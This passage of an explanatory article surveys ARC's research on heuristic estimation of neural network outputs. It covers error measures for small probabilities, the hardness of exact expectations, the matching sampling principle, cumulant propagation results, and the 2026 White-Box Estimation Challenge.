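|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.99 × 10^−6 | 2 × 10^−6 |
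| Squared error | 0.98 × 10^−12 | 4 × 10^−12 |
| Ratio to the correct value | 100 times too low | 3 times too high |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 94.4 | 0.43 |

The first estimate is better by absolute or squared error. It is still better if we divide the absolute errors by the correct value, which gives 99% and 200%. The second is better if we judge each estimate by its ratio to the correct value. An engineer deciding whether a risk is tolerable would surely prefer the second estimate, because the first makes the event look a hundred times rarer than it is.

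The last row of the table uses the measure that Wu and Hilton chose. If p is the correct probability and q the estimate, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero when p = q and depends only on their ratio. They chose it because squared error can be tiny even when an estimate of a small probability is badly wrong. If the correct value is 10^−100 and the estimate is 10^−10, the squared error is negligible, although the estimate is wrong by a factor of 10^90. The loss is undefined when q is zero, and their methods often returned zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them. They also scored the methods by the squared difference between the logarithms of p and q, and their conclusions didn't change.

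Squared error can also favor always answering "zero" over sampling when an event is rare. If an event has probability p, a sampling estimate from N runs has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N, or about p/N when p is small. Always answering zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is less than about 1/N. For a one-in-a-million event and 10,000 runs, the squared error is 10^−12 for answering zero and 10^−10 for sampling, a hundred times larger. Wu and colleagues include "zero" among the methods in their test on rare events for this reason.

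### Listing the inputs, or using a formula

Trying every input, as with the three-bit circuit, takes about a million runs for 20 input bits. For 100 bits it takes about 1.3 × 10^30 runs, which would last about 40 trillion years at a billion runs per second.

The structure of a computation can sometimes reduce the number of inputs we have to check. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits whose output depends only on the first ten. Those ten bits have 1,024 settings, and the circuit returns 1 on 49% of them. We can set the other 90 bits to anything, run the circuit once for each setting, and get the exact average. Sampling would take around 10,000 runs just to show that the average isn't 50%.

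For some networks, a formula gives the exact expected output. One example is an MLP with no constant terms and tanh activation functions, which satisfy tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Changing the sign of every input to this network changes the sign of the output. Under a Gaussian centred on zero, each input is as likely as its opposite, so the outputs cancel and the average is zero, whatever the weights are. Wu and colleagues added constant terms to their tanh networks because the estimation problem would otherwise have been trivial.

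A formula also exists for networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. Take the small network

output = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁).

The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ is Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of the ReLU of a mean-zero Gaussian is the Gaussian's standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the two ReLUs average 5/√(2π) and 1/√(2π). The expected output is therefore (5 − 2)/√(2π), or about 1.20. This holds even though both units depend on x₁, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

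This fails with a second hidden layer. Its units receive weighted sums of ReLU outputs. These sums are no longer Gaussian, and their distribution depends on how the first-layer units vary together. The algorithms of Wu and colleagues are exact for one hidden layer and approximate for more.

### Why exact counting is intractable

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that anyone will find a fast exact method for all networks, because calculating an expected output exactly can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

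We can build a network that checks the formula "(z₁ or z₂) and (not z₁ or z₃)", in which each variable is 0 or 1. One hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − z₁ − z₂), which is 1 if the first clause is false and 0 if it is true. Another computes ReLU(z₁ − z₃), which does the same for the second clause. The output unit computes ReLU(1 − the sum of the hidden units), which is 1 if both clauses are true and 0 otherwise. Four of the eight inputs satisfy the formula, so the expected output is 4/8 if all eight inputs are equally likely.

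The same construction works for a formula with 500 variables and thousands of clauses, using one hidden unit per clause. Multiplying the exact expected output by 2^500 would give the number of solutions. Such counting problems form a class called #P (pronounced "sharp P"), and a problem is *#P-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Counting the solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any, which is the standard example of a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general.

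Researchers have found many such results while studying SHAP, a popular method for dividing credit for a model's prediction among its input features. SHAP compares the model's average output when different sets of features are held fixed. The scores for one input add up to the model's output on that input minus its expected output, so anyone who can calculate all the scores can find the expected output by running the model once and subtracting the scores. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that the reverse also holds when the features are independent, so in that case the scores can be calculated quickly if and only if the expected output can.

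It follows that both are easy for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid activation functions (smooth S-shaped curves). Both are #P-hard even for logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network with a single unit that maps a weighted sum of its inputs to a number between 0 and 1. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) contains a hardness proof for networks with one hidden layer and inputs that are all +1 or −1. The proof uses one hidden unit per clause, as in the example above.

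How hard the expected output is to calculate depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as the model. If the inputs to a logistic regression are Gaussian, their weighted sum is Gaussian too, so the expected output is an integral over one variable, which a computer can evaluate to high precision. If the inputs are n bits, the weighted sum can take a different value for each of the 2^n possible inputs, and there is no general shortcut for adding up the results. Dependence between features can also make the problem hard. When the features are independent only within each of two classes, calculating the expected output of a logistic regression is NP-hard (at least as hard as finding out whether a logical formula has a solution), a fact that *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (2019) relies on in a proof.

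Even an approximate answer can be too hard to compute. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) proves that, for networks whose units fail at random, the expected error in the output is NP-hard to approximate in the worst case. The proof uses a network that detects whether a set of integers adds up to zero and then multiplies its output by an enormous factor, so one such set among exponentially many noticeably shifts the average. Sampling doesn't solve the problem, because an output that is almost always zero and occasionally enormous has a huge variance.

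These are all worst-case results. They rule out a fast method that works for every network, assuming that the problems believed to be hard really are, but they don't show that the expected output of any particular trained network is hard to compute.

### How accurate is a sampled reference value?

When experimenters can't list all the inputs or use a formula, they average the network's output over far more samples than they allow the methods under test. This average is a *reference value*, which stands in for the correct value. Wu and Hilton call theirs "ground truth", as do Wu and colleagues, but it has some error, which we can work out.

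A reference value for a small probability p, estimated by sampling N runs, has an expected squared error of about p/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives a typical relative error of 1/√(pN). The relative error therefore depends only on pN, the expected number of times the event occurs. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 occurrences. For a one-in-a-million event, that means about 100 million runs, and a relative error of 1% would take about 10 billion.

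Wu and Hilton used 2^32 samples (about 4.3 billion) to estimate the probabilities of tokens that their models rarely produce. They tested their methods on tokens with estimated probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5.

| Probability of the token | Expected occurrences in 2^32 runs | Typical relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−5 | 42,950 | 0.5% |
| 10^−6 | 4,295 | 1.5% |
| 10^−7 | 429 | 5% |
| 10^−8 | 43 | 15% |
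| 10^−9 | 4.3 | 48% |

The reference values are excellent for common tokens but rough for rare ones, and the way the tokens were selected makes the values for rare tokens too high on average. A token had to occur at least five times to reach the 10^−9 cutoff. A token with a true probability of 7 × 10^−10 would occur three times on average, but it has about an 18% chance of occurring five times or more. It would then enter the test with a reference value at least two-thirds too high.

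This probably did little harm to the comparison between methods. If the reference value is two-thirds too high, a perfect estimate gets an Itakura–Saito loss of 0.16, while the average losses in the experiment ranged from about 1.4 to 2.6. The same error would be serious for a much better method, because it would make up most of the measured loss.

The same thing happens with squared error. When we compare an estimate with a reference value computed from separate samples, the expected squared difference is the estimate's squared error plus the reference's. Suppose the reference comes from a million samples and the output has variance V.

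- An estimate as accurate as 10,000 samples has a squared error of V/10,000. The reference adds V/1,000,000, which is 1% more.
- An estimate as accurate as a million samples appears to have twice its real error.
- An estimate as accurate as 100 million samples appears to have about a hundred times its real error, and looks scarcely better than one a tenth as accurate.

A reference value therefore has to be much more accurate than the best method being tested. More computing time doesn't guarantee this, since a good formula can be accurate with little computation. Wu and colleagues used 2^34 samples, about 17 billion, for each network. Their reference values have an expected squared error of about 6 × 10^−11 times the variance, which is negligible next to the error of an estimate as good as a few million samples. But their algorithms are exact for a network with one hidden layer, so any difference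 between their result and the reference value, beyond rounding error, would come from the reference value. A network with more layers still has one exact expected output, but they have no exact formula for it and know it only to within a margin of error.

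## How did ARC's test of a good explanation change between 2022 and 2025?

In 2022, ARC's researchers proposed their first test for a heuristic estimator, which used a collection of arguments that people already find convincing. Each case consists of a quantity X, an estimate μ, and an informal argument that X is about μ. When the argument is translated into the estimator's formal language, the estimator should return μ. Christiano and colleagues also wanted it to keep that answer when someone adds misleading arguments, and to succeed on cases its designers had never seen.

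### The twin prime case

In one of ARC's cases, X is the number of twin primes below 2^256. The simple estimate, which assumes that x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, is about 3.7 × 10^72. We can correct it one small prime at a time. If x and x + 2 are both large primes, no small prime divides either of them. For each small prime, the table compares the probability that it divides neither number under independence with the true probability.

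| Prime | Divides neither x nor x + 2, if independent | True probability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | × 2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | × 3/4 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | × 15/16 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | × 35/36 |

The corrections quickly approach 1, and their product over all primes is about 1.32. This raises the estimate by about 30%, to about 4.9 × 10^72. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that no further correction matters in the long run. The conjecture agrees with the counts so far, but mathematicians expect it to be extremely difficult to prove.

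The μ in the test case has to include the corrections. If μ were 3.7 × 10^72, an estimator would fail the test for accounting for the fact that x and x + 2 are both odd or both even.

Christiano and colleagues then require that, for some formal version π of the argument, the estimator give an estimate close to μ on every set of arguments that contains π. This includes sets that an adversary has chosen to mislead the estimator.

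How close the estimate must be depends on how much we think further valid arguments could change it. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Under the presumption of independence, the probability that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. It is easy to find an argument that changes this estimate by around 2^−256, for example by running the function on one input and not getting all zeros. But an argument that changed it by even 2^−128 would be a major development in code-breaking.

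An estimator could pass any fixed list of cases by storing the answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore planned to keep a large private set of cases for testing proposed estimators. They expected to find plenty of cases. After looking at a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, partly because they had no formal standard and their judgments could have been biased.

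### Agreed answers again

The test resembles Lifschitz's list of benchmark problems for commonsense inference. Both consist of questions with answers that experts accept, and a system passes by giving those answers. An estimator that returns μ passes even if the correct value of X is different.

The correct value of a single X is a poor target, as an example with twin primes shows. The simple argument gives an estimate of about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. This error doesn't discredit the argument, because Christiano and colleagues expected the count in such a short range to vary by chance. An estimator that returned 4 without an argument for it would be correct but wouldn't explain the primes any better.

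But the accepted answers in number theory have much stronger support than those on Lifschitz's list. When students said that the second electric drill might not be in the cabinet, they showed only that people disagree about where it is. A good argument that the twin prime estimate was wrong by a large factor would refute the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. Christiano and colleagues call any significant revision "a major and surprising development in number theory", and mathematicians have had good reason to look for one.

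We can also check this estimate by drawing 100 million random numbers x below 2^256 and using a fast primality test to count how often x and x + 2 are both prime. The simple estimate predicts about 3,200 pairs and the corrected one about 4,200, with a typical sampling error of only about 65. No similar test could settle whether Nixon was a pacifist by default.

Surprise is an imperfect guide, however. The same kind of argument gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has solutions in positive whole numbers. It predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, but there are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is an identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through this identity, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The estimated probability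 then falls from 1 to 0. Before anyone noticed the identity, this equation could easily have entered the collection with the wrong μ.

### Arguments that prove too much

The 2022 test is weakest in its treatment of misleading arguments. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they had not defined "spurious argument". Instead, they chose cases in which any large revision would astonish experts, and presumed that an argument for such a revision was spurious. This doesn't help when experts have no firm expectation, as with the average output of a newly trained network.

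A definition is hard to find because rules that look reasonable can permit almost any conclusion. Harald Cramér's 1936 model of the primes treats them as a random set that contains each whole number x with probability 1/ln x. The model needs correcting because it doesn't require primes above 2 to be odd. A natural correction is to prove facts about the primes and then consider only random sets that satisfy them, but Christiano and colleagues point out that this allows arbitrary conclusions.

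An argument can use only true facts and still reach a false conclusion. For example, the primes satisfy the statement *either every member above 2 is odd, or the number of members below a million is odd*, because the first half is true. A random set from Cramér's model has no chance of containing only odd numbers above 2. If we consider only random sets for which the whole statement is true, the second half must therefore hold with probability 1. We conclude that the number of primes below a million is odd, but it is 78,498, which is even. Most people would call this argument a trick.

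### Conditions that don't use the correct value

The 2022 paper also lists six conditions that any reasonable estimator should meet:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number is that number. |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. |
| Respect for proofs | We can turn a proof that X ≥ 0 into an argument that keeps the estimate from going below 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. |
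| Irrelevant arguments | An argument that has nothing to do with X doesn't change the estimate of X. |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing. |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates. |

We can look for violations of these conditions without knowing the correct values. Most of the conditions compare an estimator's answers with one another, much as cautious monotony compares the conclusions of a default logic. Respect for proofs also requires the estimates to agree with whatever someone has proved. Christiano and colleagues deliberately did not require each new argument to bring the estimate closer to the correct value, because they thought even an ideal estimator would sometimes violate that requirement.

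They knew of no estimator that met all six conditions and didn't claim that the conditions were sufficient. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, showed why meeting them might not be enough. He built an efficient estimator for logic circuits that satisfies linearity and, up to a small numerical tolerance, respect for proofs. It collects every proved constraint and finds a set of estimates that fits them all. Many other sets would usually fit equally well, so Neyman described its estimates as "in some sense arbitrary".

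He considered taking the centre of all the permitted estimates instead. Suppose we know only that each of three circuits outputs 1 with a probability between 0 and 1. The central estimate for each is 1/2. Now we introduce a fourth circuit, which outputs 1 when the other three all do. We also include the limits its probability must obey whatever the three circuits are. This gives us no information about the original circuits, but the estimate for each rises from 1/2 to 14/25.

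Adding conditions can make the task impossible. Neyman proved that no efficient estimator for circuits can satisfy linearity and respect for proofs while keeping every estimated probability between 0 and 1, unless #P-hard counting problems can be solved quickly.

His proof uses logical formulas with k clauses, each joining three variables with "or". Some of the variables are negated, and he treats the choice of which ones to negate as an extra input. It is easy to prove that the formula is true with probability (7/8)^k over all inputs, including this extra one. For each clause, there are also eight short proofs that the formula is false when that clause is false. Suppose an estimator has all these proofs.

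- Its estimates must average 0 over the inputs that make a given clause false. Since none can be negative, each of them is 0.
- Every input that makes the formula false makes some clause false, so the estimate is 0 for all of those inputs.
- The estimates must average (7/8)^k over all inputs, and none can exceed 1. The estimate is therefore exactly 1 for every input that makes the formula true.

The estimator now gives the right answer for every input. By linearity, it also gives the exact proportion of assignments that satisfy any given formula, and counting those assignments is #P-hard.

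We therefore have to drop one of the conditions, for example by accepting an estimated probability of −0.2, but the conditions themselves don't determine which one. Neyman wrote that he wasn't convinced he had found the right set of conditions.

### Scoring errors against true values

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Its running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information, the natural estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. After a proof that √101's digit is 5, the estimate becomes 90.5, and after proofs for all twenty digits it reaches the correct value, 78.

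The estimator's estimate of what its own answer will be after it is given the first digit's proof should equal its current answer, 90. If that estimate were higher, the current answer should already be higher. Testing this condition, called *iterated estimation*, again doesn't require the correct value. ARC recognized that an estimator could satisfy it simply by having a special rule for questions about its own answers.

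They then tried a condition that does use correct values. An estimator is *accurate* over a distribution of mathematical expressions if its errors average zero. That alone is a weak requirement, because always answering 90 for sums of twenty random digits gives an average error of zero, although the typical error is about 13. A stronger version also requires the errors to be uncorrelated with certain easily computed features of the expression, because we could use any such correlation to improve the estimates. Christiano and colleagues proved that, for one family of problems, finding an accurate estimator of a simple (linear) kind is #P-hard.

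By this point, ARC was comparing estimates with the truth but had no standard for how small the errors should be. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, recalled that ARC had also tried to define a good explanation through formal requirements such as "bits of surprise". He said it was always confusing why any particular requirement was necessary. ARC now judges an explanation by the estimates it makes possible, which he thinks are obviously needed.

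### The matching sampling principle

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues had discussed sampling as a rival method that would be far too slow for tiny probabilities. By 2025, it had become the pass mark. ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle is a claim about every architecture, meaning the layout of a network without its weights. For each architecture there is an estimator, and for each choice of weights there is an explanation, such that the estimator meets three requirements for every tolerance ε above zero:

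1. **Time.** It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. **Error.** Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
3. **Method.** It is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.01, the estimator has the time of about 10,000 runs, and its squared error can be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance. This is exactly the expected squared error of 10,000 random samples. "About" means that the estimator may take longer by some constant factor. A sampling estimate meets the error limit only on average and can exceed it through bad luck, whereas the principle requires the estimator to meet it for every choice of weights. (The theorem that Wu and colleagues later proved requires accuracy only on average over random weights, as the network becomes very wide.)

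One estimator has to work for all networks with the same architecture, so nobody can design it around a particular network. A single explanation also has to work for every ε. The explanation can't be longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the list of weights, partly because ARC hopes to learn it alongside the weights during training, and partly because ARC thinks it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to contain structure much larger than the object itself.

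In the three-bit circuit, the gate-by-gate estimate meets the error limit only if the time allowed is less than four runs would take. The corrected estimate is exact, so it meets the limit for every ε.

ARC presented this version as a first attempt. It had an obvious loophole because an explanation could pass by stating the average output. ARC closed the loophole by asking about many contexts instead of one average.

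### Why only match sampling?

An estimator that only matches sampling would not help with catastrophes too rare to sample. ARC still doesn't claim that a mechanistic estimate can always do much better than sampling, because some computations contain randomness that no explanation can simplify.

ARC's example is a circuit with 100 input bits whose output depends only on the first ten. Suppose its outputs for the 1,024 settings of those ten bits look like coin flips. An explanation can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but the only way to learn the outputs is to run the circuit. The mechanistic method runs the circuit on as many different settings as time allows and estimates the output as 1/2 for each remaining setting. The expected squared errors are as follows.

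| Runs allowed | Sampling | Mechanistic | Sampling error ÷ mechanistic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0156 | 0.00024 | 65 |
| 128 | 0.0020 | 0.00021 | 9 |
| 512 | 0.00049 | 0.00012 | 4 |
| 896 | 0.00028 | 0.00003 | 9 |
| 1,024 | 0.00024 | 0 | – |

The mechanistic method has a large advantage with few runs, because its default guess of 1/2 is already good, and it is exact with 1,024 runs. In between, its advantage shrinks to a factor of four. Since the time requirement already allows the estimator a constant factor, a universal rule can't guarantee much more than equal performance. ARC expects many networks to have a range of ε where the advantage is this small, roughly where the time allowed is a substantial fraction of the time needed to work through all the unstructured randomness.

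ARC expects the estimator to at least match sampling because a large error must have a cause. Suppose a simple argument gives a circuit's average output as 0.5, but sampling gives 0.49, and the gap is too big to be chance. Some structure in the circuit, such as gates that share inputs, must account for the gap, and a complete explanation would include it. If an estimator given an explanation still does worse than sampling, ARC concludes that the explanation was incomplete.

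ARC also hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling would do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit. The practical case for the research depends on this hope, which isn't part of the principle. An estimator could satisfy all three requirements and still be no better than sampling at finding rare catastrophes.

### Which judgements remain?

Neyman, who wrote *Competing with sampling*, said that ARC had previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". The 2022 paper did propose a set of test cases, but they could show only whether an estimator accepted an argument that people already believed, not whether a new method for an unfamiliar network was good enough.

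For a network whose average output we can find, the 2025 test removes several judgements that the 2022 test required. Nobody has to find the explanation convincing, or even understand it. The correct average replaces the agreed estimate μ, so we no longer have to guess which revisions would astonish an expert. The limit of ε² times the variance replaces "close to", which Christiano and colleagues had to interpret separately for primes and for SHA-256.

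The 2025 test is also less demanding in one respect, because the estimator no longer has to withstand misleading arguments that someone adds, as it did in 2022. It needs only one good explanation, and ARC doesn't require it to check whether that explanation is true.

Deciding whether a method is mechanistic still takes judgement, but ARC can't drop the requirement. Ordinary sampling meets the limits on time and average error and needs no explanation, so the principle would add almost nothing new without it. ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide its research. Hilton says ARC can classify most cases fairly confidently, though not by a definition that others could apply. Outsiders can measure an estimator's running time and error, but they would have to rely on ARC's researchers to decide whether it is mechanistic.

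## How close have explanation-based estimates come to the correct value?

ARC's strongest results are for untrained networks. Wu and colleagues studied ReLU MLPs with no bias terms and the same number of units, n (the *width*), in every layer. They drew each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard way to initialize weights. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians.

Random weights contain no learned structure for an explanation to describe, so ARC treats the explanation as empty and gives the estimator only the weights. The results can therefore show how accurate a mechanistic estimate is, but not how much a good explanation would improve it.

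### Cumulant propagation

The estimator uses *cumulant propagation*, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. It works like mean propagation but also tracks how the values in each layer vary, both individually and together.

*Cumulants* are the statistics it tracks. The first-order cumulants of a layer are the averages of its units. The second-order cumulants are the variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the values are from being jointly Gaussian, and for a Gaussian they are all zero. If κ stands for a cumulant, then

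E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X,Y).

Leaving out the last term gives the presumption of independence. For three quantities, the formula is

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y,Z) + κ(Y)κ(X,Z) + κ(Z)κ(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z).

If we drop only the last term, we account for every relation between two of the quantities but assume no further relation among all three.

The algorithm goes through the network as follows.

1. Choose K, the highest order of cumulant to track.
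2. Start with the inputs, whose averages are 0 and variances 1. All their other cumulants are 0.
3. Multiply by the weights. Each new value is a weighted sum of old ones, so its average is the same weighted sum of their averages. The covariance of two new values is a sum over pairs of old values, with two weights in each term. A cumulant of order k needs k weights in each term. This step adds no error of its own.
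4. Apply the activation function. The cumulants after a ReLU depend on all the cumulants before it, including those above order K. The algorithm writes this dependence as an infinite series and drops the terms that it expects to be small.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each layer, and report the average at the output.

We can follow this in a tiny network with two inputs:

output = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)).

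Each inner ReLU has an average of 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and a variance of 0.341. Their difference therefore has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If we track only averages, we estimate the average output as ReLU(0) = 0. If we also track the variance and treat the difference as Gaussian, we get √0.682/√(2π), or about 0.329. The correct value is 1/(2√π), or about 0.282.

The difference isn't Gaussian, because it is exactly zero whenever both inputs are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. Its third-order cumulant is zero by symmetry, so tracking it doesn't help. Its fourth-order cumulant is 0.559, and correcting for it lowers the estimate to 0.313.

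| Highest order tracked | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.329 |
| 3 | 0.329 |
| 4 | 0.313 |
| Correct value | 0.282 |

The Gaussian approximation is poor here because the outer ReLU receives only two terms. The method suits wide networks because their neurons sum many terms. If the outer ReLU received the sum of 128 ReLUs minus the sum of another 128, all with separate inputs, the second-order estimate would be wrong by only about 0.04%.

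### Two details that mattered

A crude version of the algorithm doesn't work, even in wide networks. Suppose two units have average 0, variance 1 and covariance c before a ReLU, and are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance afterwards is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + …

At width 256, c is typically around 1/16 for two different units, and the terms after the first two make up less than 0.001% of the total. But the variance of a single unit is its covariance with itself, so c is 1. The first two terms then give 0.330 instead of 0.341, a shortfall of about 3% at any width.

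Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle cumulants that involve the same unit more than once. When K is 2, for example, they calculate the variances of Gaussian units exactly. When K is odd, they track one extra number that summarises the cumulants of the next order up. When K is 1, this number is the layer's total variance.

In tests without either adjustment, the algorithm's error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. ARC says it discovered such details only because its goal was to beat random sampling. Cumulant propagation had existed since 2022, but nobody needed to notice the error in an intuitively reasonable version until there was a number to compare it with.

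Researchers have propagated averages and variances through networks since at least 1999, when Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton did so. *Exact closed-form Gaussian moments of residual layers* (2026) gives formulas for Gaussian inputs that are exact to machine precision for ReLU and several other activation functions. According to Wu and colleagues, exact covariances between different units would make little difference to their estimates for wide random networks. The larger remaining errors come from cumulants beyond second order, which they include in their estimates.

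These cumulants take up a lot of space. At width 256, there are 256³, or about 17 million, third-order cumulants and about 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting duplicates. For K of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues also have a *factorized* version that stores the highest-order cumulants in compressed form. It gives the same answer and is faster by a factor of about n.

### The theorem

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε², because each run takes about n² operations. Wu and colleagues proved that the basic version of their algorithm achieves the same error in the same time, up to constant factors. The factorized version takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster, as long as ε² is no larger than about 1/n².

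The theorem holds for any fixed number of hidden layers as the width grows, but it doesn't specify how wide the network must be for the algorithm to do better. It also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof. The error is an average over random choices of weights, so the error for a particular network can be larger. Finally, ε can't shrink faster than every power of 1/n.

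The proof uses the fact that, with cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width. Doubling the width should therefore cut the squared error by a factor of 4 when K is 2 and 16 when K is 4.

### The experiments

Wu and colleagues tested networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They varied K from 1 to 4 and averaged the squared error over all the outputs of five random networks. The reference values came from 2^34 samples per network. They measured computation by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs.

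At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm compare with sampling as follows. An advantage of 100 means the algorithm reaches the same squared error with a hundredth of the FLOPs.

| Hidden layers | Advantage over sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | around 1,000 |
| 4 | around 10 to 100 |
| 8 | none once K reaches 4, when sampling is better |

With four hidden layers, the algorithm beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads inputs more evenly than random sampling, improved on it by a factor of 1 to 10. The GELU and tanh activation functions gave results similar to those for ReLU.

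The squared error shrank with width at the predicted rate in the wider networks. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimate worse.

Depth is the algorithm's main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. At that rate, doubling the depth multiplies the error by 8 when K is 3 and by 16 when K is 4, whereas the relative squared error of an estimate from N samples is 1/N at any depth. A wider network would make up for the extra layers, but nobody knows how to match sampling when depth grows along with width, or when the width is fixed and the required error goes to zero.

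ARC acknowledges that its algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because it made no serious attempt to optimise them for real hardware. They spend most of that time on operations that account for only a small fraction of the FLOPs, so better code might remove the problem.

### Rare events in random networks

To test their method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The expected output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. They used 205 random networks of width 256, each with three layers of ReLUs followed by the threshold, and set K to 3.

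The same number of FLOPs would cover about 5,695 sampling runs, so always answering zero beats sampling at probabilities below about 1 in 5,695. At probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, a hundred times lower, cumulant propagation still had a typical error under 30% of the probability. It did better than every method it was compared with until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than the 1-in-5,695 threshold.

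These are the most encouraging figures for ARC's hope of estimating the probability of a catastrophe. However, the event is very simple, since it depends on a single number crossing a threshold in a network with no learned behaviour.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimates for training. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce the estimated average difference between the two. This worked, but ordinary training with samples was slightly more efficient. They suggest this may be because their estimates are reliable only for random networks, and the smaller network stops being random as soon as training changes its weights.

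### A public contest on deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC invited outsiders to improve on these results by opening a contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming competitions. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each final unit. The reference values are averages over many samples. A program's score is its squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget it uses, and lower scores are better. Any fraction below a half counts as a half.

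The Alignment Research Center (ARC) allows any method in its White-Box Estimation Challenge, including sampling. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

The first phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which ended in August, used networks with a width of 256 and 32 layers, much deeper than those on which cumulant propagation had done well. The budget was 2.72 × 10^11 FLOPs per network, enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported that the best methods had tended to be variations of sampling.

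Most of the details come from contestants. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), written with help from a language model, summarises the methods that other contestants had published. It is unofficial, and many high-ranking contestants published nothing. The figures below are in units of 10^−7 and come from the public leaderboard, not from the private re-evaluation that decides the prizes.

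| Method | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, using the whole budget | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard: fixed, evenly spread directions | 2.4 | 1.55 |
| pranay212: fixed directions, with shortcuts for inactive units | 1.5 | 1.23 |
| Team Puffi: fixed directions, with a mechanistic correction | 1.9 | 0.91 |
| Team Puffi: improved cumulant propagation | 26.6 | 16.5 |

These ReLU networks have no constant terms, so doubling the length of an input doubles the output. We can therefore average over the input's length exactly and need samples only for its direction. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used a fixed set of evenly spread directions, chosen without looking at the weights. This scored about four times better than plain sampling.

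Team Puffi's entry in the last row was the most successful mechanistic method that jamesrahenry describes in detail. It keeps cumulants up to third order and uses a compressed approximation of the fourth-order ones. On 30 networks, its squared error was 77% lower than that of ordinary third-order propagation and 48% lower than that of fourth-order propagation. Its error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread directions on the same networks. The team's better entry used a mechanistic calculation of the ninth layer to correct the sampled averages, which cut the final estimate's squared error by about 18%.

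Cumulant propagation seems to fail here because small errors build up. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the earlier edition of the summary, reports a contestant's finding that each layer passes on the error in its averages at roughly full size, so the errors from 32 layers accumulate. When the same contestant tested third-order propagation, the error grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 with successive doublings of the depth. Another contestant replaced the estimated averages and covariances in every layer with the true ones, and the resulting estimate would have scored 0.55 in the units of the table, better than any of the methods listed. This suggests that treating one layer as Gaussian adds little error if the averages and covariances are correct.

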